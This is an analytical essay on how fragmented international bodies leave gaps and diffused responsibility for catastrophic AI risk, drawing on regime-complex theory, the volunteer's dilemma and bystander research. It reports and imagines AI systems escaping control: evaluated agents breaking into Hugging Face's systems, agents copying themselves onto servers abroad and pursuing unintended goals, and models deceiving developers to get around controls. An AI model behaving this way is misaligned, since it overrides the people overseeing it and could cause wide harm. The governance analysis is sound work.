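# Coverage gaps and diffused responsibility for catastrophic AI risk in fragmented international governance

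## The bodies that deal with AI internationally, and what a coverage gap is

No single international body governs artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations (UN), the G7 (a forum of seven large industrial democracies and the European Union), the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy), the Council of Europe, the European Union itself, a network of government testing institutes and several standards organisations each deal with part of it. Their members differ, and a few can make binding law while most can only advise. Scholars and officials disagree about whether this arrangement can handle the gravest risks from AI, or whether it leaves those risks with no body that has to act on them or answer for failing to.

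### The risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In December 2026 these are the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single system can write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps with little supervision. Some authors include potential danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, uses the term for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. The first definition is safer to use because it does not assume that the models could be dangerous, which is disputed.

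A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large, possibly global, scale, but definitions set very different thresholds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a standard volume on global catastrophes in 2008, thought ten thousand deaths too few to qualify and ten million clearly enough. For international governance, it is mostly enough to define catastrophic harm as harm too large and too widespread for one country to contain. Someone who used AI to develop a biological weapon could cause harm of that kind. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named this as a major risk when he briefed a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026.

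Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear or easy way to regain it. Nobody has yet seen a full case. The closest came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before people stopped them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one its makers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

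### Who does what

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states or a parent body have formally given an institution. The main mandates as of December 2026 are as follows.

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter briefs. Its findings bind no one.
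- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, brings governments and others together for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation. Its co-chairs write a summary. It cannot make rules.
- The UN Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security under the UN Charter, and its decisions can bind every member state. On AI it has mostly held debates. The United Nations agenda for one of them invited members to "consider the potential role" of the Council.
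- The OECD maintains a set of AI Principles, which governments follow voluntarily, and collects companies' reports for the G7.
- The G7 runs the Hiroshima AI Process, whose code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to manage risks and report on how they do it. Reporting is voluntary. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, drew on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026.
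- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, and matters of national defence fall outside it.
- The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law for companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they have their seat. It places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine those who break them.
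- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links the government institutes that test frontier models. It has no power over companies or states.
- The standards bodies write technical standards: ISO and IEC worldwide, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe. Companies adopt them by choice, though EU law presumes that a company which follows certain European standards complies with the AI Act.

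The bodies on this list with the widest reach generally have the least legal force. The UN panel and the Dialogue serve every country but cannot compel any of them to act. The EU can fine companies, but its law covers only its own market of 27 states. Only the Security Council can bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI companies.

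### Gaps and diffusion

A regime complex is political scientists' term for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. The one for climate change consists of treaties, scientific panels, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities. Polycentric governance is a related but stricter idea, in which many independent decision-making centres adjust to one another. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues developed it in the 1960s to explain how American metropolitan areas manage without a single government, and Elinor Ostrom later applied it to shared resources such as fisheries. A regime complex is polycentric in this sense only if its institutions adjust to one another.

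A coverage gap exists when a risk, or a step in handling it, falls within no institution's mandate, or when the institution with the mandate lacks the power or resources to act. Responsibility is diffused when several actors could act on a risk but none has a duty to, so nobody can hold any of them to account.

To see the difference, suppose an AI agent operated by a defence ministry copies itself out of the servers where it was running and keeps pursuing a goal its operators never gave it. The General Assembly confined the UN panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Council of Europe treaty leaves out national defence, and the EU's AI Act leaves out systems that serve only military purposes. The Security Council could meet once the danger was plain, but it has no scientific staff to study such systems beforehand. This is a coverage gap because no body on the list has the task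 of assessing the risk before something happens.

If a company operates the same agent, any of four existing G7 channels could take up the case. In October 2026 the chair of a G7 digital ministers' meeting issued a statement that mentions unintended AI behaviour that could lead to loss of control. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a footnote in the statement lists the four channels: a digital and technology working group, a working group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. The ministers discussed a high-level group that would coordinate the four when something serious and fast-moving happens, but they left it as an option. Responsibility is diffused because each channel has some claim to the subject and none has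 to act first.

Coverage gaps and diffused responsibility need different remedies. Closing a gap requires creating a new task. When responsibility is diffused, the tasks already exist, and someone has to make one of their holders answerable. Adding another forum would not help in the case of the company's agent and might make things worse.

Gaps also open when a body has a mandate but lacks the resources to carry it out. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged donors to help. When a UN committee voted on an AI resolution in November 2026, Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

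### One agency or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of other international regimes to weigh the case for a central AI institution. A single strong body would have more political power than many weak ones, and it would be more efficient, since small countries cannot staff many separate sets of meetings. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would face a trade-off between strict rules that drive states away and loose rules that achieve little. Other effects depend on its design. A good central body could discourage forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever institution will give it the answer it wants, though forum shopping sometimes helps, and scattered institutions sometimes organise themselves. The paper concludes that a well-designed body for a coherent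 set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. It expects fragmentation to last for the time being and recommends monitoring whether the scattered institutions are organising themselves or falling short.

In the spring of 2023 the idea of a central AI agency moved from journals into politics. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, and later proposals were modelled on the UN's climate science panel or its civil aviation agency. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies and leaves open whether a new institution should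 be tightly centralised or should steer a group of others.

The nuclear comparison drew the most criticism. As Hatz recounts, critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI is used throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use the comparison, thinks the critics overlook that people can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. The usual example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Countries that are behind in AI could reject an agency that froze the current ranking for the same reason.

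In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, March 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult for one global body. They thought the search for a single institution had already faded, and predicted a regime complex with four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and promoting collective security.

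The prediction has held up well so far. In 2025 the General Assembly added two bodies to the list and gave neither any authority over the rest. Calls for something stronger have continued, though. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. The committee vote in which Zambia abstained took place a day later. The text, introduced by Russia, merely affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and it passed by 79 votes to 57. Some of the opposition was about procedure, and the EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Even so, such a close vote on a mild text does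 not suggest that an inspection agency is near.

### The worry, and the case for many bodies

Even if every institution on the list does its job, a dangerous system could still go unstopped. The panel publishes its report, the Dialogue meets for its two days, companies describe their own safeguards, the institutes compare testing methods, and the European Commission polices its own market. Outside the EU and the developer's home country, none of those tasks includes stopping a dangerous system. No institution stands above the others to notice the missing task or assign it, and each could show afterwards that it had fulfilled its mandate. Klein and Patrick, who favour a regime complex, concede that the absence of an authoritative institution can produce gaps and make it harder to hold governments accountable.

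With most problems, institutions learn from a failure and close the coverage gap afterwards, but catastrophic risks may not allow that. The UN scientific panel found in July 2026 that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may have lost the chance to act by the time that evidence is firm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Loss of control over AI seems especially poorly covered because no treaty is specifically about it, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention at least touches on the use of AI to make a biological weapon.

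One weakness of the argument is its assumption that the missing action must be international. Nighat Dad, who was a member of the UN panel, said in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the power to slow AI lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". If she is right, two or three governments could cover much of the risk by themselves, but the rest of the world would depend on them to do it and have nobody to turn to if they didn't.

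Some see an advantage in having many bodies. Klein and Patrick argue that assessing science, spreading access and restraining military uses call for different skills and members, so a division of labour suits them better than one overloaded agency. A single agency's mistakes would also affect everyone. A small group can act where a universal one would stall, and it can begin with non-binding norms when a treaty would take years or never come. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the same trade-off from the UN's side, where the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

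The worry can stand even if much of this is true. A division of labour protects against a risk only if someone's share includes it, and with no one in charge, the bodies have to notice one another's omissions and adjust. The evidence that they do this is mixed. The OECD built and runs the reporting system for the G7's code of conduct, so two institutions with different members split a job sensibly. But the G7's own four channels belong to the same few governments, which in October 2026 were still discussing whether to set up a group to coordinate the channels.

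## How gaps form between mandates

The oversight chain for a dangerous AI system has six steps. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, assess how serious it is, notify whoever needs to know, decide what to do, act on the decision, and answer for the result. A set of institutions covers a risk only if each step is assigned to at least one of them. Different institutions can take different steps, so this test does not favour a single agency. But one missing step can make the others useless, since a warning does little good if it reaches nobody who can act on it.

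Public health has a nearly complete chain of responsibility. Under the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), a state that finds a single case of smallpox must notify the WHO, and a committee of experts can then advise on the emergency. The WHO cannot force states to follow the advice, so the chain is weak at the point of action, but everyone knows their role beforehand. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes similar planning in nuclear safety and critical infrastructure protection, where governments decide before a crisis who will raise the alarm and who will bring the others together. He argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failure and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

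### Four kinds of gap

A step can be missed because the risk falls under no body's mandate, because the relevant states or companies are outside the bodies' reach, because the bodies can only discuss the risk, or because they can act only after harm occurs. Real cases often combine several of these causes.

A gap by subject forms when a risk falls between topics. If software that manages an army's supplies escaped its operators' control, it would fall outside the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which have run since 2014, because it is not a lethal weapon. It would also fall outside the newer civilian AI bodies, which leave out military systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses ten cases to test an eight-part procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The procedure excluded a case on military AI targeting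 at the question about scope, before reaching any question about harm. Company policies have similar gaps because they sort dangers by category. Mengesha found no explicit trigger or response plan in current policies for a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself.

Some gaps arise from membership. China, for example, does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe. If a Chinese company's model escaped, the G7's four channels could be used to discuss it, but none of the participants could give the company an order. Inviting outsiders to join later may not help much. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that states which had no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them.

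The missing member can also be a company. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might notice an AI system operating beyond human control. The authors think network traffic to cloud providers is the best place to look, because an advanced agent needs computing power for every step of its reasoning and a few providers supply it. But those providers are not the ones who currently monitor AI for safety risks, and no single institution combines their kind of data with financial records and public sources to look for loss of control. The authors had no confirmed case to test their methods on, so their ranking of signals rests on expert judgement.

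A functional gap exists when many bodies discuss a risk but none can act on it. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to apply it, and the rest faced no consequences.

The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, have the same problem domestically, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models, but it tests them by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days'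 access before release. China has many agencies with a stake in AI but no clearly empowered evaluator.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists cross-border reporting and emergency response among the functions missing at the international level. It proposes an emergency mechanism that could suspend risky experiments or halt a model's deployment in several countries at once.

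A gap by time exists when rules allow or require action only after harm. Gomez and colleagues found that most reporting duties work this way under both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not count as a critical safety incident until it has caused harm such as death or injury. They found one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

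They argue for acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. A developer may know that its model has helped someone design a weapon without learning what that person did next. But Mengesha warns that false alarms from earlier triggers erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Early triggers also don't settle every case. The procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed includes loss of developer control as an immediate trigger, yet it classed their one loss-of-control incident as an alert, a level below full escalation.

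Near misses could give warning without anyone getting hurt, but few governments collect reports of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### An AI system on servers in three countries

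Suppose an American company's model copies itself onto rented servers in Germany, India and Brazil. The model is civilian, and nobody has been harmed yet. The table compares each step of the chain with the mandates institutions typically have.

| Step | Who could do it | What is missing | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer; the cloud companies that rent out the servers | Anyone with the task of combining what they see | Membership |
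| Assess | CAISI, if the developer agrees; the European Commission, for models on the EU market | An assessment of all the copies together, within hours or days | Function |
| Notify | The developer and the cloud companies, under national rules | A duty that starts before harm, and a treaty that obliges the four governments to warn one another | Time |
| Decide | Each government, for servers on its territory; the UN Security Council, for all of them | A joint decision that one permanent member cannot veto | Function |
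| Act | Cloud companies, police and cyber agencies in each country | Anyone who can order a shutdown in all three countries | Function |
| Answer for the result | National courts and regulators; the European Commission, which can fine the developer | An AI body where India or Brazil could hold the United States or the developer to account | Membership |

Every step has someone who could do part of it, usually a company or national agency, but the links between countries are missing. If Germany shuts down its copies of an AI system, those in India and Brazil keep running, and a capable system might use the delay to make more.

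National rules are too inconsistent to close the notification gap by themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, only six of which set a defined deadline. India's guidelines require notice within six hours and cover some AI-assisted attacks. Brazil's 72-hour deadline comes from a resolution for the judiciary, so it would be of little use against a cloud company. EU rules use a graduated schedule.

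Informal cooperation might still work. Police forces have jointly taken down networks of hijacked computers in many countries, although such operations usually take months to prepare. The copies would also be harder to detect if they moved from cloud servers to privately owned machines. Bollinger and colleagues note that an outside observer sees less as a system moves from the cloud to local hardware.

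### Why the gaps open and stay open

Governments usually create institutions to deal with problems they already have, and set their mandates accordingly. Frontier AI affects cybersecurity, biology, military affairs and the economy at the same time, but most ministries and international organisations handle only one of these. Officials then stretch existing powers to cover AI. In 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because it feared that they might get around the model's safeguards. This shows that a government can find authority quickly when it wants to. But export controls regulate who gets a product, so they would be poorly suited to stopping a system that had already copied itself abroad.

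A problem can also go unregulated when many regulators could take it on. In 2003, the American legal scholar William Buzbee explained this by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture or fishery together ruin it. In what he called the regulatory commons, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and regulators neglect it. This happens when several regulators could claim a problem, none has priority, and their territories do not match the problem's causes and effects.

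When several regulators share responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, people who want action don't know whom to ask. They spread their demands over many offices, and each sees only a few of them. A regulator that acts gets limited credit and cannot control the others, whose actions may undermine its rules. Since doing nothing is also unlikely to bring blame, waiting is the sensible choice for each regulator, even if all agree that the problem is serious.

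Buzbee was writing about domestic law, which is an imperfect comparison for international bodies. A national legislature can end the confusion by giving one agency the job, but nobody can do that for the whole world. However, the same few governments sit in many of the bodies that deal with AI and could settle the matter among themselves. Buzbee also expected neglect to alternate with bursts of strict regulation after a crisis, and for a catastrophic risk that regulation could come too late.

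Gaps can also form when regulators compete for a subject that brings money or influence and all want the same part of it. Asia Society describes an example from Washington in 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that mainly handles network defence, bid to lead on frontier models, and the National Security Agency also wants a major role. The resulting June order focuses on cyber capabilities. Asia Society warns that such a process may miss other dangers, including those involving autonomous behaviour and control of the model.

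CAISI has broader expertise, but in the same months the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Officials also reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. International organisations have mandates to protect as well. Benjamin Faude, a political scientist writing in The Governance Post, points out that they depend on states for resources and lose relevance if they do not supply what states want.

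States also exploit having many institutions to choose from through forum shopping. Faude argues that if each state follows only the rules that burden it least, cooperation suffers and everyone gets less of what the institutions were meant to provide. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment think rivals such as the United States and China are especially likely to go further and build competing bodies.

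Consensus rules make these gaps hard to close, because a state that benefits from one can keep it open. The best-documented examples come from climate policy. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, recount that the UN climate convention went years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimous consent and oil-exporting countries refused. Kazakhstan asked for more than a decade to join the countries that could trade carbon under the Kyoto Protocol, the convention's 1997 emissions agreement, but the other parties did not let it in. Widening an existing body's mandate is hard for the same reason. Faude and Fuss (2019), in *Coordination or Conflict*, argue that every international institution contains many players who can block such a change, so states may prefer to found a new one. A new institution can fill the gap, but it also adds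 to the number of institutions involved.

### When overlapping bodies divide the work

Keohane and Victor thought a single strong climate agency would be better than a regime complex, which is a set of loosely connected institutions, but that governments would not agree to create one. They therefore compared the regime complex with the weak universal agreement that governments might actually sign. They argued that a regime complex is more flexible across issues, because different groups of states can accept different commitments, and more adaptable over time, because states can try several approaches and keep the ones that work. They cite studies suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, did more to reduce warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol did.

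Their defence of regime complexes depends on six criteria: whether the parts fit together, whether anyone can hold the members to account, and whether the complex is effective, has clear rules, can last and keeps up with the science. They rated the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 poorly on all six. Accountability, in their sense, requires someone who can set standards, judge whether others have met them and impose sanctions, which is roughly the last step of the oversight chain. Among the international AI bodies, only the EU has such powers over developers. Adaptability also helps less against catastrophic risks, and Mengesha doubts that AI governance will have as much time to learn from experience as earlier regimes had.

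Roberts and colleagues apply this thinking directly to AI. They call the existing arrangements a weak regime complex whose members mostly work separately, and they recommend strengthening it because they think an ambitious new agency is unrealistic. They don't regard all separation as harmful, since negotiators working on autonomous weapons, for example, have little need to coordinate with engineers writing risk-management standards for businesses. Separation is harmful when the groups are responsible for parts of the same problem.

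Faude, who developed his theory with a colleague, is more optimistic about overlapping mandates. States that belong to several overlapping institutions usually want all of them to keep working, so they consider how a decision in one will affect the others. Over time, the institutions either specialise in what they do best or write one another's main goals into their own rules, which produces an unplanned division of labour.

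One example is the conflict between drug patents and public health. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement protected patents, which affected poorer countries' access to medicines. The World Health Organization began to publish reports on what the agreement meant for health. The WTO adopted a declaration that gave public health priority over patent protection, and the World Intellectual Property Organization helped developing countries write patent laws that complied with the agreement.

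This requires that the states that matter belong to all the overlapping institutions and still need them to reach their own goals. The G7 countries and the OECD meet that condition, which may be why they could split the work on company reporting so easily. The United States and China meet it much less well. Both belong to the UN, but neither seems to depend on a UN body for anything it badly wants from AI.

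The reason for creating the overlap matters too. Faude and Fuss compared three cases:

- States that disliked the International Energy Agency's focus on fossil fuels founded a separate agency for renewable energy, and conflict followed.
- China wanted more influence in development banking and led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which went on to coordinate with the World Bank.
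- A group of states thought that existing institutions could not organise funding for environmental projects in poorer countries. They founded the Global Environment Facility, and coordination followed there as well.

Faude and Fuss conclude that disagreement over rules leads to conflict, while a wish for more influence or for a missing function leads to coordination. They rely on three cases chosen to illustrate the theory, which is not much evidence. If the theory holds for AI, a new body with broad rule-making powers would probably meet resistance, because the EU, the United States and China disagree about how far to regulate. A body that only supplied a missing step, such as warning other governments about an escaped system, would have better prospects.

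Even so, bodies divide labour among themselves only when they already claim the same work. Two institutions that both assess AI models may learn to split the job, and while they overlap, each provides some protection against the other's mistakes. States have to assign any task that neither has, such as ordering a shutdown. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of international civil aviation, describes how states can reorganise institutions, including by merging them, dissolving them and rewriting their mandates.

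## Why a risk shared by many bodies may be handled by none

A risk can go unhandled even when states have assigned every step in handling it to some institution. If five bodies could warn the world about a dangerous AI system, each may leave the warning to the other four, and afterwards each can blame the others. Adding a sixth can make this worse, because each body then has one more institution to rely on.

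### The problem of many hands

Part of the trouble is that after a failure it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible, because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern government does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and he thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson (2014) explained in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a political leader who "takes responsibility" seldom suffers for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did.

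Thompson would rather ask whether each person's action or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. These questions are useful even when no one person caused all the harm. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, an inquiry could still look for the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. But the harm is often far larger than the sum of everyone's faults, and the people who knew about a flaw may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power didn't know about it.

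The same problem appears in AI as the "expertise-authority gap" that Asia Society describes in the American and Chinese governments. The gap widens across borders, because a foreign government that could block a model in its own country may never see the test results.

In Thompson's account, the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, partly because its co-chairs feared that naming people would break the commission apart. Its report explained the disaster by impersonal causes such as a "failure of imagination", so anyone who wanted to redesign the system could not tell which offices had failed and needed to change. An institution that expects this kind of inquiry has little reason to fear being blamed for inaction.

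### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the choice that such an institution faces beforehand. N actors decide at the same time whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everybody gains a benefit b, and each one that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everybody gets nothing. Every actor would therefore act if it knew that nobody else would, but would prefer that somebody else did.

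Suppose the actors are identical and each abstains with the same probability, q. In equilibrium none of them can gain by changing its behaviour, so acting and abstaining must be worth the same on average. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Abstaining is worth b unless all the other N − 1 actors abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

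q^(N−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that all N abstain is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the cost of acting is 30% of the benefit.

| Number of actors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

The chance of failure rises towards c/b because, for any one actor, the chance that all the others abstain is always c/b. If it were lower, everyone would sit back, and if it were higher, everyone would act. Adding actors therefore doesn't make the others more reliable as a group, since each becomes less likely to act. Each actor's average payoff also stays at b − c however many actors there are, the same as if it were alone and did the work itself.

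Changing how the burden is shared may not help. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, analysed a version of the dilemma in which many can volunteer but only one of them is picked to do the job and bear the burden. The chance that nobody volunteers still increases with the size of the group.

The dilemma can persist even for catastrophic risks, where b might seem enormous compared with c, because b counts only what the actor itself gains and the danger is usually uncertain at the time of the decision. Suppose that preventing a disaster is worth 100 times as much to an agency as acting costs it. If the danger is certain, c/b is 0.01 and diffusion hardly matters. If the agency thinks there is a one in thirty chance that the warning is real, the expected benefit is only about 3.3 times the cost, c/b is 0.3, and the figures in the table apply. On this reasoning, diffusion is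 worst when the signs are still weak, which is also when there is the most time to act.

### What bystanders do

Diekmann linked his model to an experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). The two psychologists wanted to explain why 38 neighbours had reportedly watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without calling the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but by then the story had started a field of study.

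The participants were university students, who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were all recordings, and the speaker in one of them appeared to have a severe seizure and begged for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the participants could neither talk to the others nor find out what they were doing. The experimenters varied how many other people each participant believed were listening, and measured how long it took to report the emergency. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. Average reaction times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively.

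Darley and Latané offered three reasons why people are slower to help when others are present. Witnesses in a group share the pressure to help, which would fall entirely on a lone witness. They also share any blame for doing nothing. And if they cannot see one another, each can assume that somebody has already acted. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference did not explain their inaction.

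The victim, however, cares whether anyone helps at all. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of helping, at least one will help 84% of the time, almost the same as the single witness's 85%. But the larger group is slower. After 45 seconds, a lone witness had helped in about half the cases, whereas nobody had in the calculated groups of five. A delay of a minute or two is probably harmless in most matters of governance, but it could be serious if an AI system is copying itself to new servers.

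People in street conflicts seem more likely to get help when there are more witnesses. *Would I be Helped?* studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and nearly four did on average. The odds of help were about a tenth higher with each extra bystander, though this is only a correlation. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, the researchers acknowledged that their definition of intervening, which included calming touches, might be too generous, and that some bystanders in these nightlife districts had probably been drinking. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that crowds generally stand by. Bystanders in a street may act differently partly because they can see both the fight and one another, which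 the students in their separate rooms could not.

Laboratory games played for money give similar results. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. In theory, about half the groups of 15 should have had no volunteer when volunteering cost 5 euros, and nearly four fifths when it cost 8. In fact, every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while groups of three had none 33% of the time when volunteering cost 5 euros and 59% when it cost 8. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer.

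*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) suggests that some people want to be the one who helps, whatever others do. In the experiment, all but one member of a group received 10 dollars, and any of them could give up a small sum to help the one who received nothing. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment. When helping cost a dollar, that share was 22% if volunteers stayed anonymous and 36% if the experimenters announced their names. A large group nearly always includes someone who wants to be the one who helps, but a small group may not.

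### From bystanders to governments

None of these experiments involved a ministry or an international organisation, and institutions are in several respects better placed than the students on the intercom. For one thing, their stakes are unequal. The symmetric equilibrium assumes identical actors, and dropping that assumption while keeping the rest of the reasoning gives odd results. Suppose one actor has a great deal at stake (c/b = 0.1) and another has much less (c/b = 0.5). Each is indifferent between acting and abstaining only if the other abstains with a probability equal to the first actor's c/b. The actor with more at stake then acts half the time, and the one with less acts 90% of the time.

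In his 1993 follow-up, *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game*, Diekmann found that his experimental data contradicted this prediction. The theory of focal points fit the data better. It holds that people who cannot agree on a plan settle on the option that stands out, which in an unequal group is naturally whoever gains most or gives up least by acting. Some diffusion of responsibility still remained. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also argue that inequality helps.

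The government most able to act on frontier AI is that of the country where the developer is based, because it has legal power over the company and can get information soonest. But it may also have the most to lose by acting, since it would be restraining its own industry while a rival country carried on. Other governments would then be waiting for the one that is perhaps least willing to act.

Institutions can also talk to each other, which Darley and Latané thought might have counteracted the diffusion they observed. A phone call between two agencies can settle in minutes who will do what. But talking helps only if someone then takes the job, and the G7 did not choose a lead among its four channels in its October 2026 discussions. Seeing what the others do doesn't prevent delay either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes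 for one member to make an investment that benefited all. About 84% of groups succeeded, but roughly two thirds of those did so at the last moment. Unlike the participants, governments watching an AI system would not know exactly when time would run out.

The same officials also meet year after year, so they can take turns, remember who did nothing and return favours. This should work well for frequent small incidents, and habits formed there might carry over to a large one. But a catastrophe may leave no later occasion to punish whoever failed to act.

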